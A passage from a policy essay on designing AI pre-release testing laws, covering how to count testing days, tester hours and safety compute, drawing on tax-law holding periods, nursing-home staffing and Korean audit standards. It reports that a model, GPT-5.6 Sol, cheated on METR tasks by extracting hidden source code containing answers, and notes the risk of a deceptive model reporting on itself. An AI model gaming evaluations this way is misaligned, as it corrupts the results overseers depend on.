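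Late access wastes days more obviously. If testers get their accounts on day 20, a third of a sixty-day period has gone. Partial access is harder to see in the records, because testers may have an account but be limited to a few requests an hour, or to a version that refuses every dangerous question. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards) and the model's raw written reasoning. A developer that withheld the last two could still report the same number of days.

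One team may also have to test several models at once. METR published its summary on Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and dated its Mythos 5.2 observations 23 September. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, also from METR, lists a larger risk assessment exercise that ran from August to October. The dates suggest that these projects overlapped. If the same testers divide twenty days equally between two models, each model's record can show twenty days of testing when the model received only ten days of work, even if nobody planned the overlap to gain an advantage.

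On other days, testers have access but do nothing, perhaps because they have finished their planned tests or are waiting for someone to fix a fault. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, had one week to test Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. According to miclchen, that week included "at least 2–3 days" of attempts to break the model's safeguards.

Days without tests can still be useful. Ball and Frazier (2026) proposed in *Kicking the Tires* that developers let CAISI test models with significant new abilities two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found a serious cyber threat, another federal agency could help local governments and businesses strengthen their defences before the model came out. They would need days after the testing to do that, so a law with this aim should set a separate preparation period, just as it should keep waiting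 and testing periods apart.

A loose definition of testing would also let ordinary work count. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that during "prerelease testing" the models helped engineers with software migrations and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Work like this does reveal what a model can do. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, extensive use by the company's own staff is the main evidence that the model could not replace its researchers. But if a law banned internal use until testing was complete and did not define testing, a company could put a new model to work on the first day and call the work a test. (Labelling capability research as safety research raises a similar problem for spending rules.)

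### How long testing has lasted

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before it released the model in March 2023. Later models had less time. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's safety staff had squeezed a new set of tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet GPT-4o's May launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams.

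Outside testers had been using snapshots of GPT-4o since early March, about ten weeks before the launch, according to the system card that miclchen quotes. OpenAI might have complied with a law that required sixty days of "testing", even though staff had only a week for the tests that mattered most. A minimum period therefore needs to apply to particular tests.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had only days to test its newest models, where they had previously had several months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Testing time has not declined steadily since then. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent three weeks evaluating it.

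The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, the shortest documented testing period for a 2026 model. Apollo Research received one checkpoint of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. A testing law should let evaluators decline for this reason and let the regulator extend the period when they do. Otherwise the developer will have complied once the period ends, even if its testers have said they cannot judge the model.

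| Model and month of release in 2026 | Outside tester | Reported access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Apollo Research | First checkpoint 12 days before release; no formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5, April | SecureBio | 8 days, with two checkpoints |
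| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | METR | 10 business days |

The figures up to April come from miclchen, who compiled them with help from Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked the results. Many developers do not publish access times, so the table may not be typical of the industry. It also leaves out the companies' own tests, which make up most of the testing.

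METR's 10 business days are half the 20 that the EU code gives as appropriate for most systemic risks. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluators, also suggests that substantially novel systems often need at least 20 business days. The comparison with the EU code is loose because the code's figure includes time to design and debug the tests. METR also based its view of Mythos 5.1 mainly on other evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an Anthropic researcher.

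The UK institute's access became less certain in September 2026. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. Ticong notes that later tests can still find problems, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch. Two weeks later the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). On 12 October Britain's AI minister announced that the institute would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

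A developer is not always responsible for late access. If a law stopped counting days whenever one named institute was absent, a government could delay a company's model by keeping the institute out. Requiring access for any qualified independent tester would be safer.

Extra days may also achieve little when testers lack good tests. In June, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. GPT-5.6 Sol posed a different problem because it cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if cheating counted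 as success. METR did not consider either figure robust.

An opinion article in The American Bazaar objects more broadly to the 30-day federal window, arguing that the government may lack the expertise to interpret what it finds. Many flaws also appear only after thousands or millions of real uses. These are good reasons not to treat sixty days of testing as proof of safety, but weaker reasons for allowing fewer days, because testers who need harder tasks need time to build them.

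### Days at risk in American and Australian tax law

Section 246(c) of the US tax code deals with a similar problem with shares. A company can usually deduct at least half of a dividend it receives from another American company. Without a minimum holding period, it could buy shares just to collect the dividend. Suppose it pays $1 million for shares, receives a $20,000 dividend and sells the shares for $980,000. Before tax, it breaks even. At a 21% rate, it owes $2,100 on the taxable half of the dividend, but its $20,000 loss saves it $4,200 if it has other capital gains to offset. After tax, it is $2,100 better off.

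The law therefore denies the deduction unless the company holds ordinary shares for more than 45 days within a 91-day window around the date when new buyers stop being entitled to the dividend. A longer holding period makes the scheme risky, because the share price might fall by far more than the tax saved. But a company could remove that risk by buying an option to sell the shares at a fixed price and waiting out the holding period.

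Congress dealt with this by excluding days on which the company has an option or a contractual obligation to sell, or has reduced its risk of loss in certain other ways. If a company held shares for 60 days within the window, but on 25 of those days had an option to sell them, only 35 days would count and it would lose the deduction. The tax authority can establish this from trading records, whereas a regulator using a general anti-avoidance clause might have to prove why the company bought the option.

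Until 1997, a company had to complete the holding period only once, and could then protect itself against losses while it kept collecting dividends. Congress closed this gap by tying the required days to each dividend. A testing law would have the same gap if a developer could complete sixty days of testing on an early checkpoint and then change the model. The law could close it by requiring some of the counted days to come after the developer finishes the version it will use.

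Australia's 45-day rule applies to a different tax benefit, a credit that shareholders receive for tax the company has already paid. Shareholders must generally hold ordinary shares "at risk" for at least 45 days, not counting the days of purchase and sale. A day does not count if the investor has less than 30% of the normal exposure to gains and losses. These days do not restart the count, so an investor who removes a hedge continues from the previous total. Investors with credits of no more than A$5,000 a year are generally exempt.

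It is hard to tell how many schemes these rules have prevented. Australia still had to legislate against "dividend washing". Investors sold shares after qualifying for a dividend, then immediately bought others that still carried the right to it, and so collected two sets of credits. Suspending the count can stop empty days from qualifying, but a regulator still has to watch for transactions the day count does not cover.

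### Britain's midnight rule

A person's tax residence in Britain can depend on how many days they spend there. Under the statutory residence test, in force since April 2013, a day normally counts if the person is in the country at midnight. This is easy to check, but someone could fly in at six in the morning, work all day and leave at eleven at night without adding to the total.

The test has an extra rule for frequent day trips. It applies to people who were resident in at least one of the previous three tax years, have at least three ties to Britain, such as a home or family there, and are in Britain on more than 30 days without staying until midnight. Each such day after the first 30 counts towards their total, so 80 day trips would add 50 days.

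Developers have the opposite incentive, since they want as many days as possible to count, but they could exploit a single daily check in much the same way. If a day counted whenever a tester logged in, a developer could provide a few minutes of working access each morning and get credit for the whole day. A better rule would measure access across the day. Like the British rule, which allows occasional exceptions, it could also ignore brief faults up to a fixed limit, so that the two sides did not argue over every interrupted connection.

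A testing law could combine these techniques as follows:

1. A day counts only if independent testers have at least eight hours of working access, at agreed usage limits, to the versions the law requires.
2. The count stops on any other day and resumes from the same total when access returns. Up to three days of brief technical faults may still count.
3. If the same testers work on two models in one day, each model receives half a day.
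4. Days that testers have full access but choose not to use still count.
5. At least the last 20 counted days must be with the version that the developer will use.

The fourth condition protects developers from slow or hostile testers, who could otherwise delay a model indefinitely by not showing up for work. Rules about staff and hours should address whether the testers work hard.

### One sixty-day period counted in three ways

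Suppose a law requires 60 days of testing before internal use. A developer files a checkpoint on day 0. Outside testers get access on day 20, post-training ends on day 50, and the testers receive the final version the same day. If the law counts calendar days from the filing, the developer can start using the final version on day 60, with 60 days of testing on the official record. By then, the outside testers have tested some version for 40 days and the final one for only 10.

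If the law suspended the count until testers had access, the sixty days would run from day 20 to day 80. If it restarted the count when the final version was ready, they would run from day 50 to day 110.

| How the law counts | First day of use | Days outsiders had any version | Days outsiders had the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar days from filing | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| Only days with access | 80 | 60 | 30 |
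| Restart for the final version | 110 | 90 | 60 |

Suspension deals with late access by delaying the start of use by 20 days. The developer can avoid this delay by giving testers access on day 0, which is what the legislature wants. In this example suspension also triples the testers' time with the final version, but only because post-training happened to end on day 50. If it had ended on day 75, testers would have had five days with the final version by day 80, and the requirement for 20 days with that version would have moved the start of use to day 95.

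A restart gives testers the full sixty days with the final version, and makes sense if that version differs enough from the filed checkpoint to count as a new model. The delay also hurts the developer, because at the median gap of 49 days between frontier releases, two newer models would be due before day 110.

### When a restart discourages repairs

Testers are the people most likely to find a reason to change a model during the testing period. Suppose they discover on day 55 that it gives useful help with making a biological weapon, and the developer can train it to stop by day 57. If any change to the weights restarts a sixty-day count, the developer cannot use the repaired model until day 117, although it could have used the unrepaired one from day 60.

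The developer then has a reason to argue that the fault is tolerable, or to block dangerous answers with a separate filter instead of retraining. A filter may work well, but it does nothing if someone steals the weights and runs the model without it. Testers might also hesitate to report a minor fault if they knew doing so would delay the company by two months.

To see how large this penalty could be, suppose that each round of testing has a 50% chance of revealing a fault near its end, and that repairs take no time. A developer that repaired nothing would finish in 60 days. If every repair restarts the 60 days, a developer that fixes faults will need two rounds on average, or 120 days. If each repair instead leads to a 10-day check, with the same chance of revealing another fault, the average is 70 days, which is the original 60 plus an average of one check. Fixing faults therefore adds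 an average of 60 days under the strict rule and 10 days under the shorter check.

The ten-day check should repeat the failed test and include a standard set of others, because training that removes one fault can introduce another. In the weapon example, use would begin on day 67. The developer would describe the repair to the testers in advance and include no other training in it. If the check showed a material increase in a dangerous ability, the full sixty days would start again. A limit of perhaps three short checks would stop a company from presenting continuous post-training as a long series of repairs.

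The rule should be less strict for models already in use. If a company finds a serious fault in a model that its staff or customers use, a strict restart would leave them using the faulty version for another sixty days. The law should let the company replace it as soon as a quick test shows that the repair works and has not made the model more dangerous in other ways. The ten-day check could follow while the repaired version is in use.

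## What counts as a tester or an hour of work

To guarantee a particular amount of work, a legislature has to set a minimum number of people or hours as well as days.

None of the AI laws and proposals described so far sets a minimum for testers or hours of work. The EU code asks for "adequate staffing" and "adequately qualified" outside evaluators, in a passage quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. It also requires developers to give their risk managers human, financial and computing resources, but doesn't say how much, according to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*. One set of recommendations on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu does give staff numbers, but for the regulator. It would expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200.

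People can dispute what "adequate" means, so a legislature might instead require a number of testers, such as 20 for each model. The tactics below are all predictions, although taxpayers and nursing homes have tried close equivalents of some of them.

| Tactic | What the developer reports | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Retitling product staff | Ten new "safety engineers" | They go on building the product |
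| Counting on-call or training hours | 40 hours of testing a week | The tester tests for 25 hours and spends 15 on call or in courses |
| Naming people who work mostly elsewhere | A senior researcher on the testing team | She attends one meeting a week |
| Sharing a contractor | One full-time outside tester | Two other developers report the same person |
| Hiring unqualified staff | A tester | He pastes prompts from a list and cannot interpret the answers |
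| Counting AI agents | 500 testers | 500 copies of one model run the same script |

Most of these arrangements have legitimate uses. An engineer who built a model's tools may be very good at finding ways to misuse them, and an evaluator who works with several developers, as METR does, can compare their models. A law that banned part-time or shared testers would exclude these people, so it is better to count only the time they spend testing.

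### Twenty names and 507 hours

Suppose a law requires 20 testers and a developer names 20. Seven of them test full-time and eight half-time. The other five work for a contractor that divides their time equally among three developers. At 40 hours a week, the developer gets

7 × 40 + 8 × 20 + (5 × 40) ÷ 3 ≈ 507 hours

of testing a week. That is the work of 12.7 full-time testers, and 37% less than the 800 hours that 20 of them would provide. Over sixty days the developer gets about 4,340 hours instead of 6,860. If the other two developers also list the five contractors, the three companies' reports will show 15 outside testers where there are only five.

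A minimum of 800 hours a week would expose the shortfall. Moving the eight half-time testers to full-time work would add 160 hours, but the developer would still need more people. An hourly minimum also gives the developer more reason to stretch the definition of an hour. If a fifth of the 507 hours were spent on training courses and waiting for calls, only about 405 hours of testing would be left, which is the work of about ten full-time people.

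### Five hundred hours in American tax law

Since Congress passed section 469 of the tax code in 1986, the US tax authority has had to decide which hours count. Before then, people with high salaries bought into loss-making businesses they took no part in running, and used the losses to reduce their tax. Section 469 generally prevents this unless the owner "materially participates" in the business.

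The Code of Federal Regulations' *Material participation* (2014), a temporary regulation dating from 1988, lists seven ways for an owner to qualify as materially participating in a business. The simplest is to work in the business for more than 500 hours during the year, or about ten hours a week. An owner can also qualify with more than 100 hours if nobody else worked more. The last test is broader and requires the owner's work to be regular, continuous and substantial, but an owner who worked 100 hours or less cannot pass it.

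In general, any work an owner does in the business counts. The regulation excludes work only if owners of such a business do not customarily do it and one of the main reasons for doing it was to get round the limit on losses. In the regulation's example, a lawyer who owns part of a professional football team pays his or her spouse to work there as a receptionist for 15 hours a week. A spouse's hours count as the owner's, so over 50 weeks the lawyer would otherwise have 750 hours and pass easily. But team owners do not customarily work as receptionists, and the lawyer arranged the job for tax reasons, so none of the hours count.

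If the spouse had done work that owners normally do, the hours would have counted despite the tax motive. A staffing rule for AI should likewise count hours of real testing, even if the developer hired the testers only because the law required it. Many developers would hire testers for that reason, and the legislature would want them to. The rule could even ignore motive, because a receptionist's hours are not testing hours whatever the reason for reporting them. It could list the work that counts, such as designing tests, running them, trying to break safeguards and analysing the results.

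The tax regulation also excludes much of what an owner does as an investor. Time spent studying financial statements, summarising them for personal use or monitoring the business without managing it does not count unless the owner is directly involved in daily management or operations. The equivalent at an AI company would be a vice-president who reads the testing team's weekly report. This work is useful, but a developer could add many such readers without running any more tests.

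### On-call time and missing records

The US Tax Court dealt with on-call hours in *Moss v. Commissioner* (2010). James Moss worked full-time at a nuclear power plant, and he and his wife owned several rental properties. They claimed a $40,490 loss on the properties for 2007. To deduct all of it, he had to qualify as a real estate professional, which requires, among other things, more than 750 hours of services a year. This test is separate from the 500-hour one, but the same regulation governs how taxpayers prove their hours.

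Moss claimed 645.5 hours, including nearly 138 hours of travel. To make up the difference, he argued he had been on call for his tenants whenever he was not at the plant. Judge Wells rejected this because the statute counts hours in which a taxpayer "performs" services, and Moss had performed none while he waited. The couple lost $31,318 of the deduction and owed a $1,614 penalty.

An AI law could require developers to have someone on call to shut down a model in an emergency. But those hours should count towards a separate requirement, or a company could meet its testing minimum by putting twenty people on call, even if they did no testing.

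Moss also had poor records. His 2007 calendar showed what he had done and on which dates, but not for how long, and he did not write his summary of the hours until October 2009. He said the records covered only 75 to 85% of his time, but the court refused to add hours he could not document. Accepting even the 85% figure would have raised his total to about 759 hours, enough for this part of the test. He would still have failed another part, because his job at the plant took up far more of his working time.

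The regulation does not require daily logs and accepts any reasonable proof, including appointment books and narrative summaries. But courts will not accept what they call a "ballpark guesstimate" made after the event, and they may also reject a detailed log that is implausible. *Rental Real Estate Activities Determined To Be Passive and Accuracy-Related Penalty Applied*, from Iowa State University's CALT, describes one such case, *Bogner v. Commissioner* (2014). A couple with full-time jobs produced logs in which one of them spent every spare hour working on their rental properties, and the court did not find the logs credible. In *Moon v. Commissioner* (2016), the court let a couple deduct their rental losses because they had kept logs at the time, as the American journal The Tax Adviser explains. It denied them some depreciation deductions for lack of adequate records.

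An AI regulator should be stricter than the tax regulation by requiring records made at the time of the work. A landlord who repairs a boiler may have no reason to write down the hours, but a frontier developer already logs most use of its models. The regulator could compare a tester's timesheet with those logs. Some real work, such as designing a test, barely appears in the logs, so the regulator should ask about a gap between the two records before deducting any hours.

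### Staff shared between companies

Companies in low-tax jurisdictions have often existed mainly on paper, with a local address and a director who is also a director of many other companies. From 2019, under pressure from the EU and the OECD, the Cayman Islands, Jersey and several similar jurisdictions introduced economic substance laws. These laws apply to a company's operations, unlike the economic substance doctrine that American courts use to examine particular transactions.

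The laws cover companies in certain businesses, such as banking, insurance, fund management and shipping. A covered company must generally manage its affairs locally and have adequate local spending, premises and qualified staff. It must also carry out its core income-generating activities there, the work that earns its money. A shipping company, for example, might have to manage its crews and maintain its ships from the island, and holding an annual board meeting there would not be enough.

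A company may outsource this work to a local firm if it can supervise what the firm does. The firm's staff then count toward the company's requirement, but no two clients can claim the same hours. If a firm's six employees split their time equally among three clients, each client can count the equivalent of two people.

A testing law could adopt this rule almost unchanged. In the example of the 20 testers, each developer would count the five contract testers as 1.7 full-time testers. The contracting firm would report its staff's hours to the regulator, which could check that the three developers' combined claims did not exceed the firm's total. The equivalent of local activity would be work on the covered model itself, so hours spent testing an older model would not count.

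The substance laws don't define an adequate number of employees. The number depends on the company's business and income, so a small company may need only one or two. This avoids forcing small companies to hire staff they don't need, but leaves the same uncertainty as the EU code's "adequate staffing". A testing law could instead set a fixed rate, such as a certain number of hours for each covered model.

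The EU tried and failed to write a common test for shell companies. In December 2021 the European Commission proposed a directive, known as Unshell, that would have required companies with certain risk factors to report whether they had their own premises, a bank account, and local directors or employees, according to KPMG's *EU Unshell Directive* (2022). The directive would have presumed that a company without these was a shell and denied it certain tax benefits, unless it could show commercial reasons for its structure.

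All the member states had to agree, and by June 2024 the talks had been stuck for months on the substance criteria, as Agence Europe's *European Commission tries new approach to proposal on shell companies* reported. Governments then considered a weaker version, under which they would exchange information about suspicious companies. But EU rules known as DAC6 already required reports on many cross-border tax arrangements. Many governments thought amending DAC6 could achieve the same aims, according to Elvinger Hoss' *ATAD 3 / Unshell Directive proposal officially dropped!* (2025). They also worried about duplicate reporting and its cost, as ATOZ's *Today, EU Council confirms abandonment of the Unshell Directive Proposal* (2025) explains.

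The Council stopped work on the proposal in June 2025, and that October the Commission announced that it would withdraw it, according to the Council of the European Union's *ECOFIN report on tax issues* (2025). The Commission's June 2026 tax package left out the substance tests, according to Macfarlanes' *European Commission's tax simplification package*. But the Commission's revision of the reporting rules would give the Council five years to agree on substance criteria, according to PwC's *European Commission publishes recast of all Directives on Administrative Cooperation*.

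The failure suggests that legislators may agree that companies should have real staff but disagree on how to recognise them. An AI staffing rule would be easier to pass if it drew on records that developers already keep. The failure is little evidence of whether the tests would have worked, because no company ever had to meet them.

### Nursing homes before and after payroll reporting

The best evidence on how record-keeping affects reported staffing comes from American nursing homes. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, publishes ratings of each home's staffing. The ratings used to depend on unverified figures that homes supplied for the two weeks before an inspection. Homes could sometimes guess when an inspection was due and bring in extra staff beforehand. In April 2018, Medicare switched to daily payroll records covering the whole year.

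KFF Health News' *‘Like A Ghost Town’* compared the two sets of figures for more than 14,000 homes. Seven in ten had lower staffing under the payroll method, and the average fall was 12%. A quarter of homes reported having no registered nurse at work on at least one day in the last three months of 2017.

Medicare discouraged the comparison because the two methods covered different periods and counted hours differently. Payroll records may leave out overtime by salaried staff, and some homes complained that the new system deducted meal breaks that employees had not taken. Part of the 12% may therefore reflect a change in definitions rather than exaggeration by the homes.

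A 2019 *Health Affairs* study by Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski avoids much of this problem by looking at changes within the payroll data. It covered 15,399 homes from April 2017 to March 2018, according to McKnight's *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*. Staffing rose sharply in the two weeks around an inspection. It returned to normal after the inspectors left, as Grabowski says in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019). Different reporting methods cannot explain this rise, because the same method recorded staffing before, during and after the visit.

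The daily records also showed shortages that an average would hide. *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (Williams, Zheng and White, 2019) found that staffing was about 17% lower at weekends than on weekdays, and that registered nurse staffing was 38% lower. In the Geng study, 54% of homes met the staffing level Medicare expected for their residents on fewer than a fifth of days. That level was not a legal minimum, so falling below it did not break a staffing law.

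An AI regulator that checked a developer's testing team during one announced week would probably see a similar temporary increase. Continuous records would prevent this, but payroll data would work less well at an AI company. About four in five nursing home employees are paid by the hour, so payroll shows how long they worked. A salaried engineer's pay is the same whether she spends the week testing or building a product. The regulator would need timesheets and access logs to tell the difference.

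### Cheaper staff and the quality of care

Even with better records, a regulator needs other evidence to know whether a minimum improves the work. Many US states set minimum hours of nursing care for each nursing home resident. Chen and Grabowski (2015), in *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes*, followed homes in California and Ohio as these minimums changed. Nursing hours per resident rose by 5% on average, and inspectors found fewer severe problems.

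But the rules counted an hour from a nurse aide the same as an hour from a better-paid professional nurse, and did not count support staff at all. Homes responded by shifting the mix towards aides and cutting support staff. An AI developer facing a plain minimum of 800 hours might similarly hire junior contractors to run prepared tests, and pay for them by cutting the engineers who maintain the testing software. The tests might then fail more often, even with more testers.

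In 2018, California raised its minimum for nursing homes from 3.2 to 3.5 staff hours per resident per day and added a requirement that certified nurse aides provide at least 2.4 of those hours. Bowblis and Brunt (2024), in *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?*, compared California with neighbouring states that had not changed their rules, to help separate the effect of the law from wider trends. Total staffing rose by 4.8%, but in 2019 only about 90% of homes met the new total and about 70% met the minimum for aides. Only three of the 13 quality measures improved by a statistically significant amount, and two of those met only a lenient standard of significance.

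A larger study by Werner and colleagues, which the University of Pennsylvania's health policy institute, Penn LDI, summarised in 2026, examined nearly 6,900 nursing homes in 22 states over 14 years. State minimums raised staffing without causing closures, contrary to the industry's warnings. Labour costs rose by about $273,000 a year per home, but net revenue from patients rose by about $546,000, for reasons Werner could not fully explain. Most of the extra staff were practical nurses and nursing assistants, not registered nurses. The study shows that employers can afford a staffing minimum, and it fits the earlier finding that they meet it mainly with cheaper staff.

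In 2022, Florida changed its law on who counts as care staff. It lowered the hours required from nursing assistants and let others, such as feeding assistants, provide part of the 3.6-hour daily total, so homes could meet the same total with less nursing. Peterson and Jester (2025), in *Reducing minimum direct care staffing requirements in Florida nursing homes*, found that direct nursing care fell from 3.93 hours per resident per day in April 2021 to 3.60 in October 2022, while hospital admissions and emergency visits increased. They compared Florida only with itself, when homes across the country were short of staff after the pandemic, so the law may not have caused all of the decline.

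These studies are good evidence that a minimum increases the hours that count toward it, by about 5% in the two studies of particular states. The evidence that it improves quality is weaker. An AI law that set separate minimums for experienced testers and support engineers would make substituting cheaper staff harder, but the regulator would have more definitions to enforce.

### South Korea's standard audit hours

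Auditing a company's accounts resembles testing a model in that the client wants to finish quickly and outsiders can't easily tell how thorough the work was. Under a law that took effect in November 2018, South Korea's accountants' institute sets the standard number of hours an audit should take, based on the company's industry and size.

The Korean Accounting Association studied the results using a sample of 13,526 companies. The average time spent on an audit rose by 34%, from 1,526.9 hours in 2014–2018 to 2,049.8 hours in 2019–2021, according to Asia Business Daily's *Increase in Audit Hours and Fees, Quality Improvement*. The average fee rose by 65%, from 115.6 million to 190.7 million won.

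Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform* reports that audit hours rose by 38.4% and fees by 84.1% over the four years from 2017. Fees rose faster partly because the fee per hour rose by 30.2%, which the study attributed to auditors taking advantage of another part of the reform. Under that part, the authorities designated the auditor for some audits, so the client could not look for a cheaper one. An AI developer that had to buy hours from a few approved evaluators could face the same problem.

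The evidence on quality is less clear. The researchers looked at discretionary accruals, which are accounting estimates that managers can use to shift profits between years, and at how often auditors required corrections. They found some improvement, which the newspaper's headline called "minimal". More corrections could mean that auditors were more careful or that the accounts were worse, and the researchers acknowledged that both measures are open to interpretation. The study compared periods before and after the reforms, which arrived together, so it cannot isolate the effect of the standard hours.

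The standard also seems to matter more for some companies than for others. *표준감사시간 산출모형의 적정성 검토*, a study of the formula behind it, found that actual hours generally exceeded the standard at listed companies but fell short at unlisted ones. The standard has little direct effect where auditors already work more hours than it requires. Some of the shortfall at unlisted companies may arise because the rules exempt some smaller companies or apply only part of the standard to them.

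Korean regulators have also had to consider how to compare a senior auditor's hour with a trainee's. *The Effect of KICPA Audit Proficiency on Discretionary Accruals* (Kim and Lee, 2019) discusses this problem. An AI regulator could give trainees' hours less weight. Suppose three of the seven full-time testers in the earlier example are trainees, and a trainee's hour counts as half. Their 120 hours a week would count as 60, and the developer's total would fall from 507 to 447. The developer would then have a reason to promote its trainees early, so the weights should depend on experience that the regulator can verify, not on job titles.

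### AI agents as testers

Since 2025, Korean auditors who use digital technology to work more efficiently have been able to apply a lower standard for audit hours, according to Asia Business Daily's *To Companies Excelling in Governance and Utilizing Digital Audit Technology*. The software reduces the hours that people have to work, but it does not count as an auditor.

The same approach would suit AI agents, which can already do some of the testing. Counting their hours directly would make an hourly minimum meaningless. A developer that ran 1,000 copies of an agent for one day would log 24,000 hours, more than three times what 20 full-time people work in sixty days. The copies would also tend to miss the same faults. If they were copies of the model under test, the developer would be relying on a possibly deceptive model to report its own deception.

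A regulator could instead count only people's hours and reduce the minimum when a developer shows that its automated tests work. The developer might run its testing agents on older models with faults that human testers had already found, and report how many of those faults the agents detected. If the agents found nearly all of them, the regulator could lower the weekly minimum from 800 hours to 600. People would spend the remaining hours designing new tests and checking the agents' results, including some cases where the agents had found nothing wrong.

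## What counts as safety spending or safety compute

Legislators could also require a developer to spend a minimum share of its money or computing power (compute) on safety. Compute is easier to count than staff hours because data centres log it, but a chip does much the same arithmetic whether it is making a model safer or more capable.

### Minimums for safety and caps on capability research

The AI Futures Project suggests two minimums, 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety, which would leave 5% for research that makes models more capable. The group assumes that, even with honest compliance, the safety research would improve capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on capability research. The effective share for capability research would then be about 10%, twice what the rule appears to allow.

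The group would prefer to make a company publish the code and results of its safety work, or donate the compute to outside nonprofits, rather than ask auditors to decide what counts as safety research. It expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and developers to know far more about it than any regulator. A company could still do capability research with its safety compute, but it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. Auditors would see the unpublished originals and could approve exceptions to publication, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture.

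Publication could also make the safety research less useful. A company that has to publish its experiments may keep its best training code out of them, and a safety method that works with older code may fail on the newest model. The group's alternative is a minimum that doesn't require publication. Auditors would check that the work was for safety and estimate how much the company would gain from any capability insights, and the government would adjust the minimum accordingly.

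Other proposals limit capability research directly. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on all research compute, a progressive tax below the cap, and a separate limit on each training run in case companies evade the cap and the tax. IFP, an American policy institute, proposes that once automated AI research crosses a risk threshold, the government should encourage companies to move compute and staff to serving customers, building new applications, or research on safety and society's defences. Those categories are broad, and a company could describe much general capability research as work on a new application.

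A company that relabels capability research as safety research makes it easier to meet both a minimum for safety research and a cap on capability research, because the relabeled work counts toward the minimum and no longer counts against the cap.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. Both announced their departures in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left.

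Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the company never delivered the compute. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team received an ordinary quarterly allocation far below 20%. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the problem worsened after Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions.

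One source said nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year followed by a very large share at the end. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing for three years without breaking its promise. According to the sources, the team never came near the full amount, but the vague wording made it hard to say at any given moment that OpenAI had broken its promise.

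The promise also covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured by July 2023. Suppose that came to 100 units and the company's total then doubled every year. After four years it would have 1,600 units, and the promised 20 units would be 1.25% of that total. A law would need to specify which total the percentage applies to, and require the company to meet that percentage every quarter so that it could not put off the work.

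The AI Futures Project says many companies have since begun giving METR, an outside evaluator, information relevant to its Frontier Risk Report. The AI Futures Project counts how companies divide their compute as relevant information. It doubts that companies will volunteer more, because disclosure isn't in their competitive interest. Without public figures, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has kept a promise like OpenAI's.

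### Inflating the safety share

No law yet requires a minimum share for safety, so the tactics in this table are predictions.

| Tactic | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling dual-use research as safety work | Training a model to follow instructions, which also makes it easier to sell | Publication, or auditors who estimate the gain in capability |
| Counting idle or obsolete chips | Giving the safety team the oldest hardware | Count work done, not chips assigned |
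| Inflating internal prices | Charging the safety team more for chips than they cost | Count chip-hours, or value them at market prices |
| Moving capability research elsewhere | An affiliate rents cloud chips for it | Count all compute that the corporate group owns, rents or pays for |
| Working ahead | Generating training data before a limit begins and using it afterwards | Require companies to declare stored data when the limit begins |

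Dual-use research is the hardest to deal with because a company may sincerely consider it safety research. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI systems do what people want, but it also helped turn language models into popular products. Any fair definition of safety research would probably have included this training method.

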